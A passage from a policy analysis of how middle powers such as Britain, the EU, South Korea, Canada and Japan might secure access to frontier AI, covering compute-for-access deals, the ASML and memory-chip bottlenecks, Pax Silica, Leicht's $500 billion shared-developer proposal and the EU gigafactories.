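Allies could determine whether the United States or China has the larger manufacturing base. China accounts for about 28 per cent of world manufacturing output and the United States for about 17 per cent. Without allies, the United States could match China only if its AI multiplied factory output by about 1.65 times as much as China's AI did. Japan, Germany and South Korea together add about 14 per cent, which would put the American side slightly ahead even if both sides' AI were equally good. This assumes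 that allied factories would serve American aims, which their governments might not accept.

Leicht advises middle powers to buy only enough compute to run crucial services at home and otherwise focus on industries that AI will need. He thinks voters would accept this more easily than a bet on AI itself, because it supports existing companies and would still be useful if AI fell short of expectations. He also wants governments to negotiate early, since he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

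The United States might use AI to build the industries it now relies on allies for. Leicht doubts that it could replace everything its allies supply while also racing China, and factories take years to build. But the United States is already subsidising chip plants at home, so an ally's bargaining position could weaken within a decade.

Land and electricity look like a weaker offer than machines or memory, even though the shortage of power for American data centres should make foreign sites attractive. On 20 November 2026, Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said he would stop a planned site in Finland, which had already joined the American-led supply-chain group. He gave no details and admitted that he hadn't yet told his own officials,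 so the tax may never happen. Still, a government offering electricity in exchange for access can't assume that Washington wants it.

### How a compute-for-access deal works

In a typical deal, the host country provides a site, planning permission and a grid connection. A developer builds the data centre with investors' money, usually after a large customer has signed a long contract to use it. The US government permits the export of the chips. The host gets some jobs and tax revenue. If it has bargained well, it also gets a reserved share of the computing power and a written promise of access to models.

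The United Arab Emirates came fairly close to this in 2025. It offered money and energy for a huge campus in Abu Dhabi and promised to finance data centres at least as large in the United States. In return, Washington agreed to let it import large numbers of advanced chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the UAE as having chosen dependence from a position of strength.

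Britain's agreement with the United States is much looser. The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). These pledges are not part of the agreement, whose text is in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*.

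| | The UK-US deal | What assured access would require |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Companies, under separate pledges | Named companies with deadlines |
| Who pays | The companies; neither government commits any money | The companies, with a penalty for pulling out |
| What Britain gets | Joint research, some shared computing time, and cooperation between AISI and CAISI | A reserved share of computing power and a lasting right to use new models |
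| What happens on breach | Nothing automatic, because the deal creates no legal obligations | Compensation, or a British right to take over the chips |

Either government can leave the technology deal by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they can't agree on a date. The United States could suspend it without giving notice because, under Section III, the deal operates only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement. Washington did so in December 2025 after seeking concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, cited Section III when he told Britain that it had to make progress on trade first, as News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal* reported.

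The trade disputes concerned American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax. The tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises roughly £800 million a year. Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood found in late October that the tax and the safety rules were still holding up an agreement.

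The companies' investments ran into trouble for more local reasons. OpenAI had planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England with Nvidia and the British developer Nscale, and perhaps 31,000 later (The Next Web, *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK*, 2026). In April 2026 it paused the project until regulation and energy costs improved (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). In October, Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer that Nscale was planning in Loughton, Essex, where the grid connection was running late (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*, 2026). Britain can't offer electricity in exchange for access to AI unless it has enough at a low price.

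A stricter contract would have offered more protection against the companies than against the US government. If that government orders a company to stop serving foreigners, the company will obey and break the contract. A useful guarantee would therefore have to come from the government, for example as a standing exemption for Britain in American export rules. A later administration could cancel the exemption, but only openly and probably with some delay.

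If the data centre were on British soil, Britain could keep the chips running after a cut-off. But an American company could still withdraw its closed models, and Britain would then have to run an open-weight model.

### ASML, the Dutch bottleneck

ASML, a Dutch company, is the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the light in the older machines that ASML also sells. Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features, so a factory can fit more transistors on each chip.

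To make the light, the machine drops about 50,000 tiny beads of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A laser hits each bead twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. Lenses would absorb this light, so a series of mirrors carries it to a patterned mask and then to the silicon wafer. The mirrors have to be so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre.

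ASML depends on other companies for much of this. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the lasers, both in Germany. ASML's American subsidiary Cymer, which it bought in 2013, develops the light source in San Diego. Thousands of other suppliers provide parts.

A rival would have to master all these parts and then make them work together day and night in a factory. ASML, partly funded by Intel, Samsung and TSMC, took about 20 years to get from early research to machines chipmakers could use for mass production. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, didn't bring an EUV machine to market. By the end of 2025, a Chinese project had reportedly built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

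The United States has had influence over ASML since the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, much of which took place in US government laboratories. ASML needed American permission to join that research in 1999. When ASML wanted to ship an EUV machine to China in 2019, American officials reportedly found that the machine contained too few American parts for US law to apply. They pressed the Dutch government instead, and it did not renew the export licence.

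The US government has since widened its legal powers. In October 2022, it barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, so ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later, it removed the minimum American content required to apply US law to some of ASML's older machines, so a single American part could be enough if the machine was going to an advanced Chinese factory. The rule exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls. In September 2024, the Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines.

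The Dutch government can therefore decide the details of its controls but can't easily loosen them. This weakens its negotiating position, because it can't credibly threaten to sell China better machines if the United States withholds AI. Either government could still halt EUV production. The Dutch government could block sales to American chipmakers, but the US government could then stop Cymer from sending light sources to ASML.

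### South Korean memory

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so it needs very fast memory close by. High-bandwidth memory provides this with a stack of thin memory chips placed beside the processor. In 2025 two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made about four-fifths of the world's supply. Micron, an American company, made nearly all the rest.

South Korea has less of a monopoly on memory than ASML has on EUV machines, but a halt to its exports would do damage much sooner. Suppose about 300 EUV machines are in use and ASML adds 50 a year. If ASML sold none for a year, chipmakers would have about a seventh fewer machines than expected, and the existing ones would keep working. But every new AI chip needs memory, so if South Korea stopped exports and Micron couldn't expand, production of AI chips could fall by up to four-fifths once stocks ran out.

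| | ASML's EUV machines | South Korean high-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | All of it | About four-fifths in 2025 |
| American alternative | None | Micron, which would need years to replace the missing supply |
| When a halt in exports would hurt | Over years, or much sooner if ASML also stopped repairs | Within months |
| How Washington could respond | Withhold light sources | Restrict chipmaking tools, or put pressure on South Korea over defence |

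Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea could easily cut off supplies to the United States alone. Most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, and Nvidia's processors are combined with their memory mainly in Taiwan. To hurt American AI companies, either government would have to stop sales to TSMC, which would also hurt every other country that buys advanced chips.

### Would a threat to withhold work?

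Suppose a cut-off from American AI costs an ally *L*, and withholding its own exports would end the cut-off with probability *p*. Withholding costs the ally *C* in lost sales. The United States retaliates with probability *q*, which costs the ally a further *R*. The ally gains by carrying out its threat only if

*p* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *R*.

In an invented example, losing access to American AI would cost a country €10 billion, and withholding its bottleneck supplies would have an even chance of ending the cut-off, for an expected gain of €5 billion. Withholding would also lose the country €3 billion in sales and carry a 75 per cent chance of retaliation costing €8 billion, for an expected cost of €9 billion, so the threat would not be credible. If the country depended on American AI so heavily that losing it would cost €30 billion, the expected gain would rise to €15 billion and the threat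 would become credible. This suggests that a bottleneck protects a country much better against a long, severe cut-off than against a brief or partial one.

The June 2026 directive fits this pattern. It applied to Dutch, Japanese and South Korean users as much as to anyone else, so having a bottleneck doesn't deter every cut-off. It also ended after 18 days, long before a halt in machine sales could have had much effect. It is unclear whether a threat to withhold supplies would have worked, because, as far as is publicly known, none of these governments made one.

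Washington has shown that it will threaten tariffs over much smaller matters. In June 2026, one day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs on any country with a digital services tax (Stan (2026), *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The EU refused to give way, but in August Britain signalled that it might reconsider its tax, after the Trump administration warned that the threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura (2026), *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Andy Burnham's government, which had replaced Keir Starmer's that summer, reportedly wanted to keep the tax until there was a global replacement.

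Limiting chip exports would be a natural American response to a country that withheld memory chips or chipmaking machines. The EU has committed to buying at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement, so European data centres will depend on American suppliers for years. Allies would find it even harder to justify risking American military support over access to AI. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles.

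China used export controls on rare earths to win a concession from Washington in 2025. But it had less to lose from American retaliation than an ally would, because it does not rely on American military protection and the United States had already denied it the best chips.

The EU could make a more credible threat than the Netherlands alone. ASML's mirrors and lasers come from Germany, and a tariff on one member would bring the others into the dispute. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since December 2023, lets the bloc restrict exports in response to economic pressure. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, would have to agree that the pressure amounted to coercion. Governments that rely heavily on American protection against Russia might well refuse.

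A middle power may not need to make an explicit threat. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that it look for a form of mutual dependence that would make Washington reluctant to cut it off. American officials know that Nvidia needs South Korean memory, even if no minister in Seoul ever mentions it. This gives South Korea some influence when Washington decides which allies get a new model, a decision in which small favours could matter a lot.

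### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to organise these dependencies through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. The initiative aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models among friendly countries and reduce their reliance on China. Members agree to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they also promise to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or provide any remedy for one that loses access.

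By 1 June 2026, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia had joined the US-led chip alliance Pax Silica, along with EU members Greece, Finland and Sweden, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). The European Commission wanted the whole EU to join so that members would deal with Washington together. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands agreed. France portrayed the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. Along with several other governments, it asked whether membership would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and foreign investment. The Commission checked with the US State Department and told these governments that the declaration wasn't legally binding.

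The Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). At the time, the American order still kept Europeans from using Anthropic's newest models. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined the same week, and that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, put the total at 24 members after they joined. The article also quoted Ding Chun, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned that Europe might have to buy more American products and follow American rules abroad.

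France and Ding have a point about dependence, but signing has little legal effect. American export controls applied to European companies before the EU joined and would still apply if it left, and membership has brought the EU little that it could enforce. The main benefit so far is a place in the discussions, which could matter if Washington later gives members better access to chips or models.

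Helberg also announced in June that 35 countries had signed a separate "Declaration on AI Opportunity". He called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The EU had adopted a package of measures for technological sovereignty in the same month, but the Commission presented the two as complementary.

Washington may soon also ask its partners to stay out of initiatives that rival Pax Silica. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories (The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*). The department warned that countries couldn't combine the two, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", though it didn't name China. The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when or whether the department would send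 it, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the report.

An expelled country would currently lose some shared investment opportunities and the goodwill of American officials. That may be enough to discipline a government that hopes for American chips, but it is a small penalty for one that mainly uses free Chinese models.

### China's organisation, and joining neither side

The rival initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the wishes of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and said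 that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" couldn't govern AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). WAICO's stated aims are general, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and Xinhua mentions no guaranteed supply of models or chips.

Poorer countries have a good case for leaning towards China, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap and no foreign government can switch them off. Saif Khan, a former adviser at the US Commerce Department, told Axios that calls for AI sovereignty would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, at least on the margin.

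But a downloaded model goes out of date, and in August Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post. China also has too few advanced chips to promise other countries much computing power, and its rare earth controls suggest it is no more dependable a supplier than the United States.

The UK, Japan, South Korea and most EU members have a further reason not to align with China, because they depend on American military protection and share intelligence with Washington. Russia's membership makes WAICO especially awkward for Europe. The EU had received no formal invitation to join by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

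A country can also join both groups, though Kazakhstan is the only one known to have done so. It has minerals that both sides want, which may give it more freedom than most countries. How the United States responds will show other governments how risky joining both is.

Non-alignment is easier in companies and public offices than in diplomacy. A German manufacturer can use an American model for its hardest engineering problems and a Chinese open-weight one for routine paperwork without any agreement between governments. Chatham House uses the term "hedging" for a national version of this, in which a government buys from several countries, insists that their systems work together, and builds its own only where a cut-off would be intolerable, for example in defence. Japan already does some of this, relying on Nvidia and American cloud companies but also investing in Japanese-language models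 for government.

Hedging takes expertise that smaller countries may lack, and it costs more than buying everything from one supplier. A ministry that avoids formal commitments can still find it hard to switch suppliers once its staff, data and software have adapted to a single company's product. Suppliers may also distrust a customer that mixes American cloud services with Chinese hardware, particularly in defence.

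### Informed dependence

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging. The first two can support each other, because a country with a specialised product can use it to bargain for better terms of alignment. Chatham House recommends that governments audit their supply chains, concentrate investment in one or two areas and block foreign takeovers of strategic companies. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of the London company DeepMind for more than $500 million as a serious strategic loss for Britain.

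For countries that align with a superpower, it recommends what it calls informed dependence. The government accepts that it will rely on the superpower but puts the terms in writing, including what access it gets and when the supplier may suspend that access. It keeps enough experts to test and run foreign systems, watches for signs that the relationship is deteriorating, and prepares a way to leave the arrangement.

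The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives Britain unusually good knowledge of American models, but Britain's technology deal with the United States doesn't guarantee access to any of them. The deal can be suspended without progress on trade, a condition that protects Washington more than London. A better agreement might require the US government to consult Britain before a cut-off and give hospitals, banks and power companies several months to switch to alternatives. Washington would find these promises much easier to accept than a permanent right to every new model.

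How much a country should give up for better terms depends on which of Carnegie's four scenarios it expects. Bargaining is most valuable in Chokepoint World, where Washington restricts its best models, but Washington would also demand the most in return for access there. If American officials came to see a model mainly as a weapon, they might refuse to share it even with the country that supplied the memory for its chips.

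In Tiered Access, where progress is slower, the strategy could move a country from a lower tier to a higher one, and negotiators would have time to settle the details. Access is worth less in the two scenarios where cheap alternatives are nearly as good. A country that controls a bottleneck would still earn money from it in both, because open-weight models also need chips. In Transform or Die, if a government used its best officials and its political goodwill to secure American models, its competitors could use free ones to reorganise their factories and hospitals first.

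## Building AI capacity at home or with partners

A government that doesn't want to rely on a bargain with Washington can build some AI capacity alone or with partners. Politicians call this "sovereign AI", but they use the term for three aims with very different costs.

| Aim | What it takes | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model of one's own | Millions of chips, leading researchers and hundreds of billions of dollars | Losing the best AI for years |
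| A good-enough fallback | A weaker model, home-made or downloaded, and enough chips to run it | A sudden or temporary cut-off |
| Control over where systems run | Data centres under local ownership and law | A foreign government demanding the data or closing the data centre |

Canada has an unusually precise definition of control over where AI systems run. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Canadian companies can claim up to 80 per cent of their computing costs from a C$1 billion public fund if their provider is Canadian-owned, makes its decisions in Canada and keeps the data there. If they use the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company, they can claim at most 50 per cent.

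Who owns a data centre matters because the US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). But a Canadian-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips still needs American permission to buy more. If its customers use a closed American model, the US government can also cut off their access to it.

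A country can use a foreign model as a fallback. For example, a health service could keep a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and switch to it if an American service stopped. This costs far less than training a model, but a defence ministry may not trust Chinese software.

### A shared frontier developer for $500 billion

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the June 2026 directive, sets out a detailed plan for a group of democracies to build a frontier AI developer outside the United States and China. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core of the group. He would also welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would risk their relations with Washington.

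The developer would work like a private company, under a founding group of about seven people with a strong record in AI research and management. It would buy the useful parts of companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere without keeping their structures. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the project, to keep ministries from interfering in the research. Governments would own the company and could sell shares later, which Leicht compares to the arrangement at Airbus, the European aircraft maker. A government that left early would lose what it had put in.

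| Item | Leicht's estimate, four years ($bn) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI coding agents | 3 |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht admits that his numbers could be a long way off. Some are also inconsistent. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year, but at that pay they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. He also budgets $3 billion for electricity, which would run 6 gigawatts of data centres for only about a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Neither problem changes the total much.

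The plan would cost $125 billion a year. Five American companies expected to invest at least $700 billion between them in 2026, an average of at least $140 billion each. Leicht thinks the comparison is misleading because these companies need chips to serve billions of people, while his project would mostly do research at first.

The partners could afford the project. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so it would take about 0.5 per cent of their combined GDP. The share would fall to about 0.35 per cent if Britain, Japan and South Korea joined. By comparison, NATO members have promised to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on core defence by 2035. But in an interview with Reed (2026) in June, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost, which would already bring it to about $600 billion.

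Leicht expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If things went well, a frontier model would follow within about two years of the project's launch. This looks optimistic, since he points out that Meta and xAI have struggled despite already having vast amounts of compute.

The timetable also depends on American help. AI coding agents already do much of the work at leading developers, and the best agents are American. The project would have to rent agents from its competitors until it had its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones.

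The United States could also stop the project by refusing to export chips. Leicht thinks a government that withheld Fable from its allies would be unlikely to keep selling them the means to build an equivalent. Washington could impose tariffs, share less intelligence, reduce its help for Ukraine, or offer one member a special deal to leave. Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials, and hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the project because it wants more customers. But his core group includes the Netherlands and not South Korea, so it could withhold lithography machines but not memory chips, and withholding memory chips would have a faster effect.

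Leicht doubts that governments will attempt the project, but he thinks a cheaper version would be a pointless response to American restrictions. If Washington kept the best AI to itself, a company trying to stay only a few months behind would have nothing to copy, and its model would be too weak to matter. If Washington kept selling access, importing models would be cheaper.

This argument leaves out the cases in between. An order covering every American model for three months could seriously disrupt a hospital, and a weaker model would keep most of the hospital's work going. That possibility justifies having a fallback, but not spending $500 billion. Leicht accepts that such a model has some uses, including working securely with private data and modestly reducing American bargaining power.

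### Brookings' plan for industrial AI

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would keep some control over the most important layers of the AI supply chain and accept dependence elsewhere. They would share large training runs, data centres, testing and some datasets, and each country would build its own applications on top.

The plan concentrates on AI for factories, transport and other physical systems, where American companies are less entrenched. China is already strong there and installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends competing in hospitals, power grids, ports and defence, where buyers may refuse Chinese controllers however cheap they are.

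European and Asian manufacturers have valuable data from their machines but don't want competitors to see it. Federated training lets them build a shared model while keeping the raw data inside each factory. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central computer, which combines them and returns an improved model.

The plan is narrower than Leicht's but may not be much cheaper. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national programmes could provide only tens of billions. Public purchasing could fill part of the gap, because a company with a guaranteed order can borrow against it. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 1 per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the total public funding for the gigafactories.

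However, a hospital that has to buy a worse system would bear some of the burden, and trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. The main advantage over Leicht's project is that each part is useful on its own. A shared model for railway maintenance would be worth having even if the partners never trained anything else together.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's largest project is its July 2026 tender for up to seven AI gigafactories. Private groups will raise the money and build the sites. The EU and its member governments will promise to buy computing time, which should make it easier for the builders to borrow.

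Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the limits on EU funding for AI gigafactories. The EU can pay at most 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its contribution. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on its post-2027 budget, which governments haven't yet agreed.

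Four of the sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and the other three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The total is at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of the number in Leicht's plan. If the whole programme costs €30 billion, each chip and its share of the data centre would cost €50,000 (about $58,000). Leicht allows at least $92,000, which includes extra for inexperience and security, but the difference suggests that €30 billion may not be enough.

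In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender, promised to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to begin operating within 18 months. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline for one part of the tender is now 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The first sites are therefore unlikely to open before the middle of 2028. The size of the world's largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate the largest would be about six times as big by then.

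The sites will also depend heavily on American companies. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a presentation by a European Commission official (Ceccarelli, 2026), put Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for AI chips and systems at about 100 per cent. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*.

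American cloud companies could also be among the largest customers. Open Future found that the tender lets global companies reserve capacity and exempts the services they sell from some of its sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory could therefore receive public support as a sovereign project while Microsoft used much of its capacity, although the chips would still be on EU territory.

The EU's leaders held their first detailed discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty and promised a proposal for financing it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The money would come from private investors and the next EU budget, and would pay for computing power and Europe's own top models, among other things (trend.at, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026).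 The €500 billion is similar to Leicht's total but has no comparable plan behind it. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes even the much smaller gigafactory programme as caught up in the dispute over that budget.

### National programmes

The national programmes mostly aim for a fallback or for control over where systems run. None has anything close to the resources in Leicht's plan.

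| | Money | Chips | Dates | Dependence on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | 18,000 Nvidia chips in the first phase of a site near Paris | Planned for 2026 | Nvidia chips, Microsoft money and customers |
| UK | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit | 5,448 Nvidia chips in the Isambard-AI supercomputer | Twentyfold growth in public AI computing by 2030 | Nvidia chips, American cloud companies and models |
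| Canada | C$2 billion for compute, up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere | 500 megawatts proposed, enough for at least 250,000 chips at Leicht's ratio | Cohere's promised investment due by 2030 | Nvidia as supplier and investor |
| Japan (Noetra) | 44 investors, plus public support | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | General model around 2028, robotics model around 2030 | Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | About ₩530 billion (nearly $400 million) for the model project | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised to government and industry in 2025 | Four notable models in the first half of 2026 | Nvidia chips, though Nvidia needs Korean memory |

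ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the funding Mistral raised in 2025, so Mistral already has some backing from elsewhere in Europe. Mistral now rents out computing power and hosts other companies' models as well as training its own. According to Brookings, this shows how hard it is for a European company to compete on models alone. Offering these services could still be a sensible business, because a French bank, for example, may care more about where its data goes than about having the best model.

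Britain's Sovereign AI Unit works like a venture capital firm, according to Liu. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, founded in London. The investment may bring Britain research jobs and better medicines, but it wouldn't provide a substitute if Britain were cut off from American models. The unit's entire £500 million would pay for about two days of Leicht's project. British researchers can use Isambard-AI, a large public supercomputer in Bristol, but Noetra's cluster would have five times as many chips, and they would be newer.

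Canada's programme includes up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres and up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, according to the OECD. In April 2026 the government opened applications to build the largest public machine. In November it proposed backing 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) warns that Canadian-owned computing capacity will be smaller and probably more expensive than what American companies rent out. Meta has promised C$13 billion for one data centre in Alberta.

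The Canadian government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which sells AI that businesses and governments can run with more control over their data. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7 billion on Canadian computing infrastructure, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The government will pay in stages so that it can check progress. The full investment would buy less than 5 per cent of the company, which is worth about C$35.7 billion, so these conditions probably give the government more control than its shares do.

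Japan has chosen a strategy close to Brookings'. Noetra is developing models for robots, factories, transport and health care, with help from companies such as Sony, Honda and SoftBank. Japanese newspapers reported in late 2025 that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion (a little over $6 billion) over five years on a venture of this kind. Brookings suggests that other countries start by investing in Noetra's work and promising to buy the results.

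South Korea has its companies compete to build AI models. The government chose five teams in 2025, gave them chips and other support, and began eliminating the weaker ones. Its target was 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models, which would make a good fallback if access to those models were cut off. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model used a component from China's Alibaba. A model with a Chinese component would still work after a cut-off, so excluding such models does more to build Korean expertise than to secure supply.

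### Why pooling is hard, and possible answers

Every government wants the data centre, the jobs and the leading company on its own territory. The EU expects to place its gigafactories in at least seven countries. Spreading them out makes them easier to agree on but less useful for training one very large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and long distances slow that exchange.

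There has been some cooperation. Eighteen member states signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid to link sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia, with another site planned in Sweden. Separate sites can also serve customers or train smaller models without exchanging much data.

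Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had its own finances, responsibility for delivering aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had little capital and no product that any single organisation was responsible for, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. For AI, Brookings recommends giving members access in proportion to their contributions and deciding major spending by a large majority, so that no single country can block it.

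EU borrowing is harder to fix. All 27 governments must agree the long-term budget, and member states must ratify any new source of revenue. The EU must also start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028. In late November 2026, von der Leyen reported broad support for an EU digital services tax, though sharp divisions over the budget remained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Trump has threatened 100 per cent tariffs over such taxes, so raising money this way could provoke Washington.

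Brookings suggests a joint European bond for AI, alongside national funds and private investment. EU governments can sometimes go ahead with joint borrowing even if a few refuse to take part. In December 2025, for example, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia from the cost. A smaller group could also fund an AI company directly from national budgets, though it would lose the advantage of the EU's size.

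Britain has talent and money but no vote on the EU budget, and the gigafactories must be in EU countries. It would have to negotiate a price for joining a larger project. In November 2025, talks on British entry to the EU's €150 billion defence loan scheme collapsed over how much Britain should pay. Canada reached a deal on the same scheme days later, so the EU can admit outsiders. British companies have an easier route. For example, the London-based cloud company Nscale is part of the Nordic-Baltic bid.

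Europe has more electricity for a project like Leicht's than its high prices suggest. Running 6 gigawatts of data centres all year would take about 53 terawatt-hours, and France exported about 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024. But France's neighbours use that power, and new data centres need grid connections that can take years. Leicht would spread the sites across countries with spare capacity, such as France, Finland, Australia and Spain. He points out that Germany built terminals for imported gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, when its government treated them as urgent.

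Researchers may be politically the hardest resource to share. Leicht's budget allows $40 billion for about 3,000 technical staff, or roughly $3.3 million each a year, and governments would have to defend those salaries to nurses and teachers. He argues that the project must hire from American companies because their staff know unpublished methods. Washington could respond by restricting Americans' work for the project, as it did in 2022 with their work for advanced Chinese chip factories. AI companies are also sharing less information among their own teams, so each hire would bring less of that knowledge.

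## Adopting AI quickly instead of building it

A country can benefit from a frontier model without building one, just as it benefits from foreign aircraft and medicines. If AI raised output by 2 per cent in an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, the gain would be £60 billion a year. A country that paid a fifth of this to American suppliers would still keep £48 billion, and it would avoid the cost and risk of a project like Leicht's. But companies and public services would have to change how they work to achieve this gain, and the country would lose it if its supply of AI were cut off.

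### Ding's argument from earlier industrial revolutions

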